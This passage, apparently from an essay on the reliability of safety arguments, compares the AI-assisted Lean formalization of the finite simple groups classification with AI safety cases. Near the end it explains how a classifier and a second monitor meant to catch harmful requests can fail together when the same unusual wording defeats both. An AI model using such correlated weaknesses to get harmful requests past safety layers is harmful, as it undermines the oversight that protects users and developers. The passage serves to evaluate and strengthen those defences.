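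The classification of finite simple groups gives a more favourable picture of expert review. This theorem gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems in the published work were minor, such as misprints or omitted conditions. Another 34 problems were more notable, or about one for every 440 pages.

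The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. The proof relied on a false assertion, and Axiom's team found counterexamples to it, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem itself is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

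Experts accepted a faulty proof for 40 years, but they were right about the theorem and about the classification as a whole. Part of the reason may be that mathematicians use a theorem in many other places, where a false result would eventually cause contradictions. They also have no opponent who benefits from a gap in the proof. A system that people try to misuse does have such opponents, who will look for gaps and need only one, so its safety case is more like HAWK's security argument than like the classification.

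Lean can't settle a safety case, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and the assumptions are often the doubtful part. Suppose a developer argues that a classifier and a second monitor each miss one harmful request in 100, so only one in 10,000 will get past both. That is correct if the two fail independently, but if the same unusual wording defeats both, the true figure could be as high as one in 100.

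Automated search could expose this error by sending the same requests through both layers and counting how many pass. But somebody first has to notice that the argument assumes the layers are independent. The developer may never have written that assumption down, and most reviewers in the experiment overlooked a similar omission, a missing limit.
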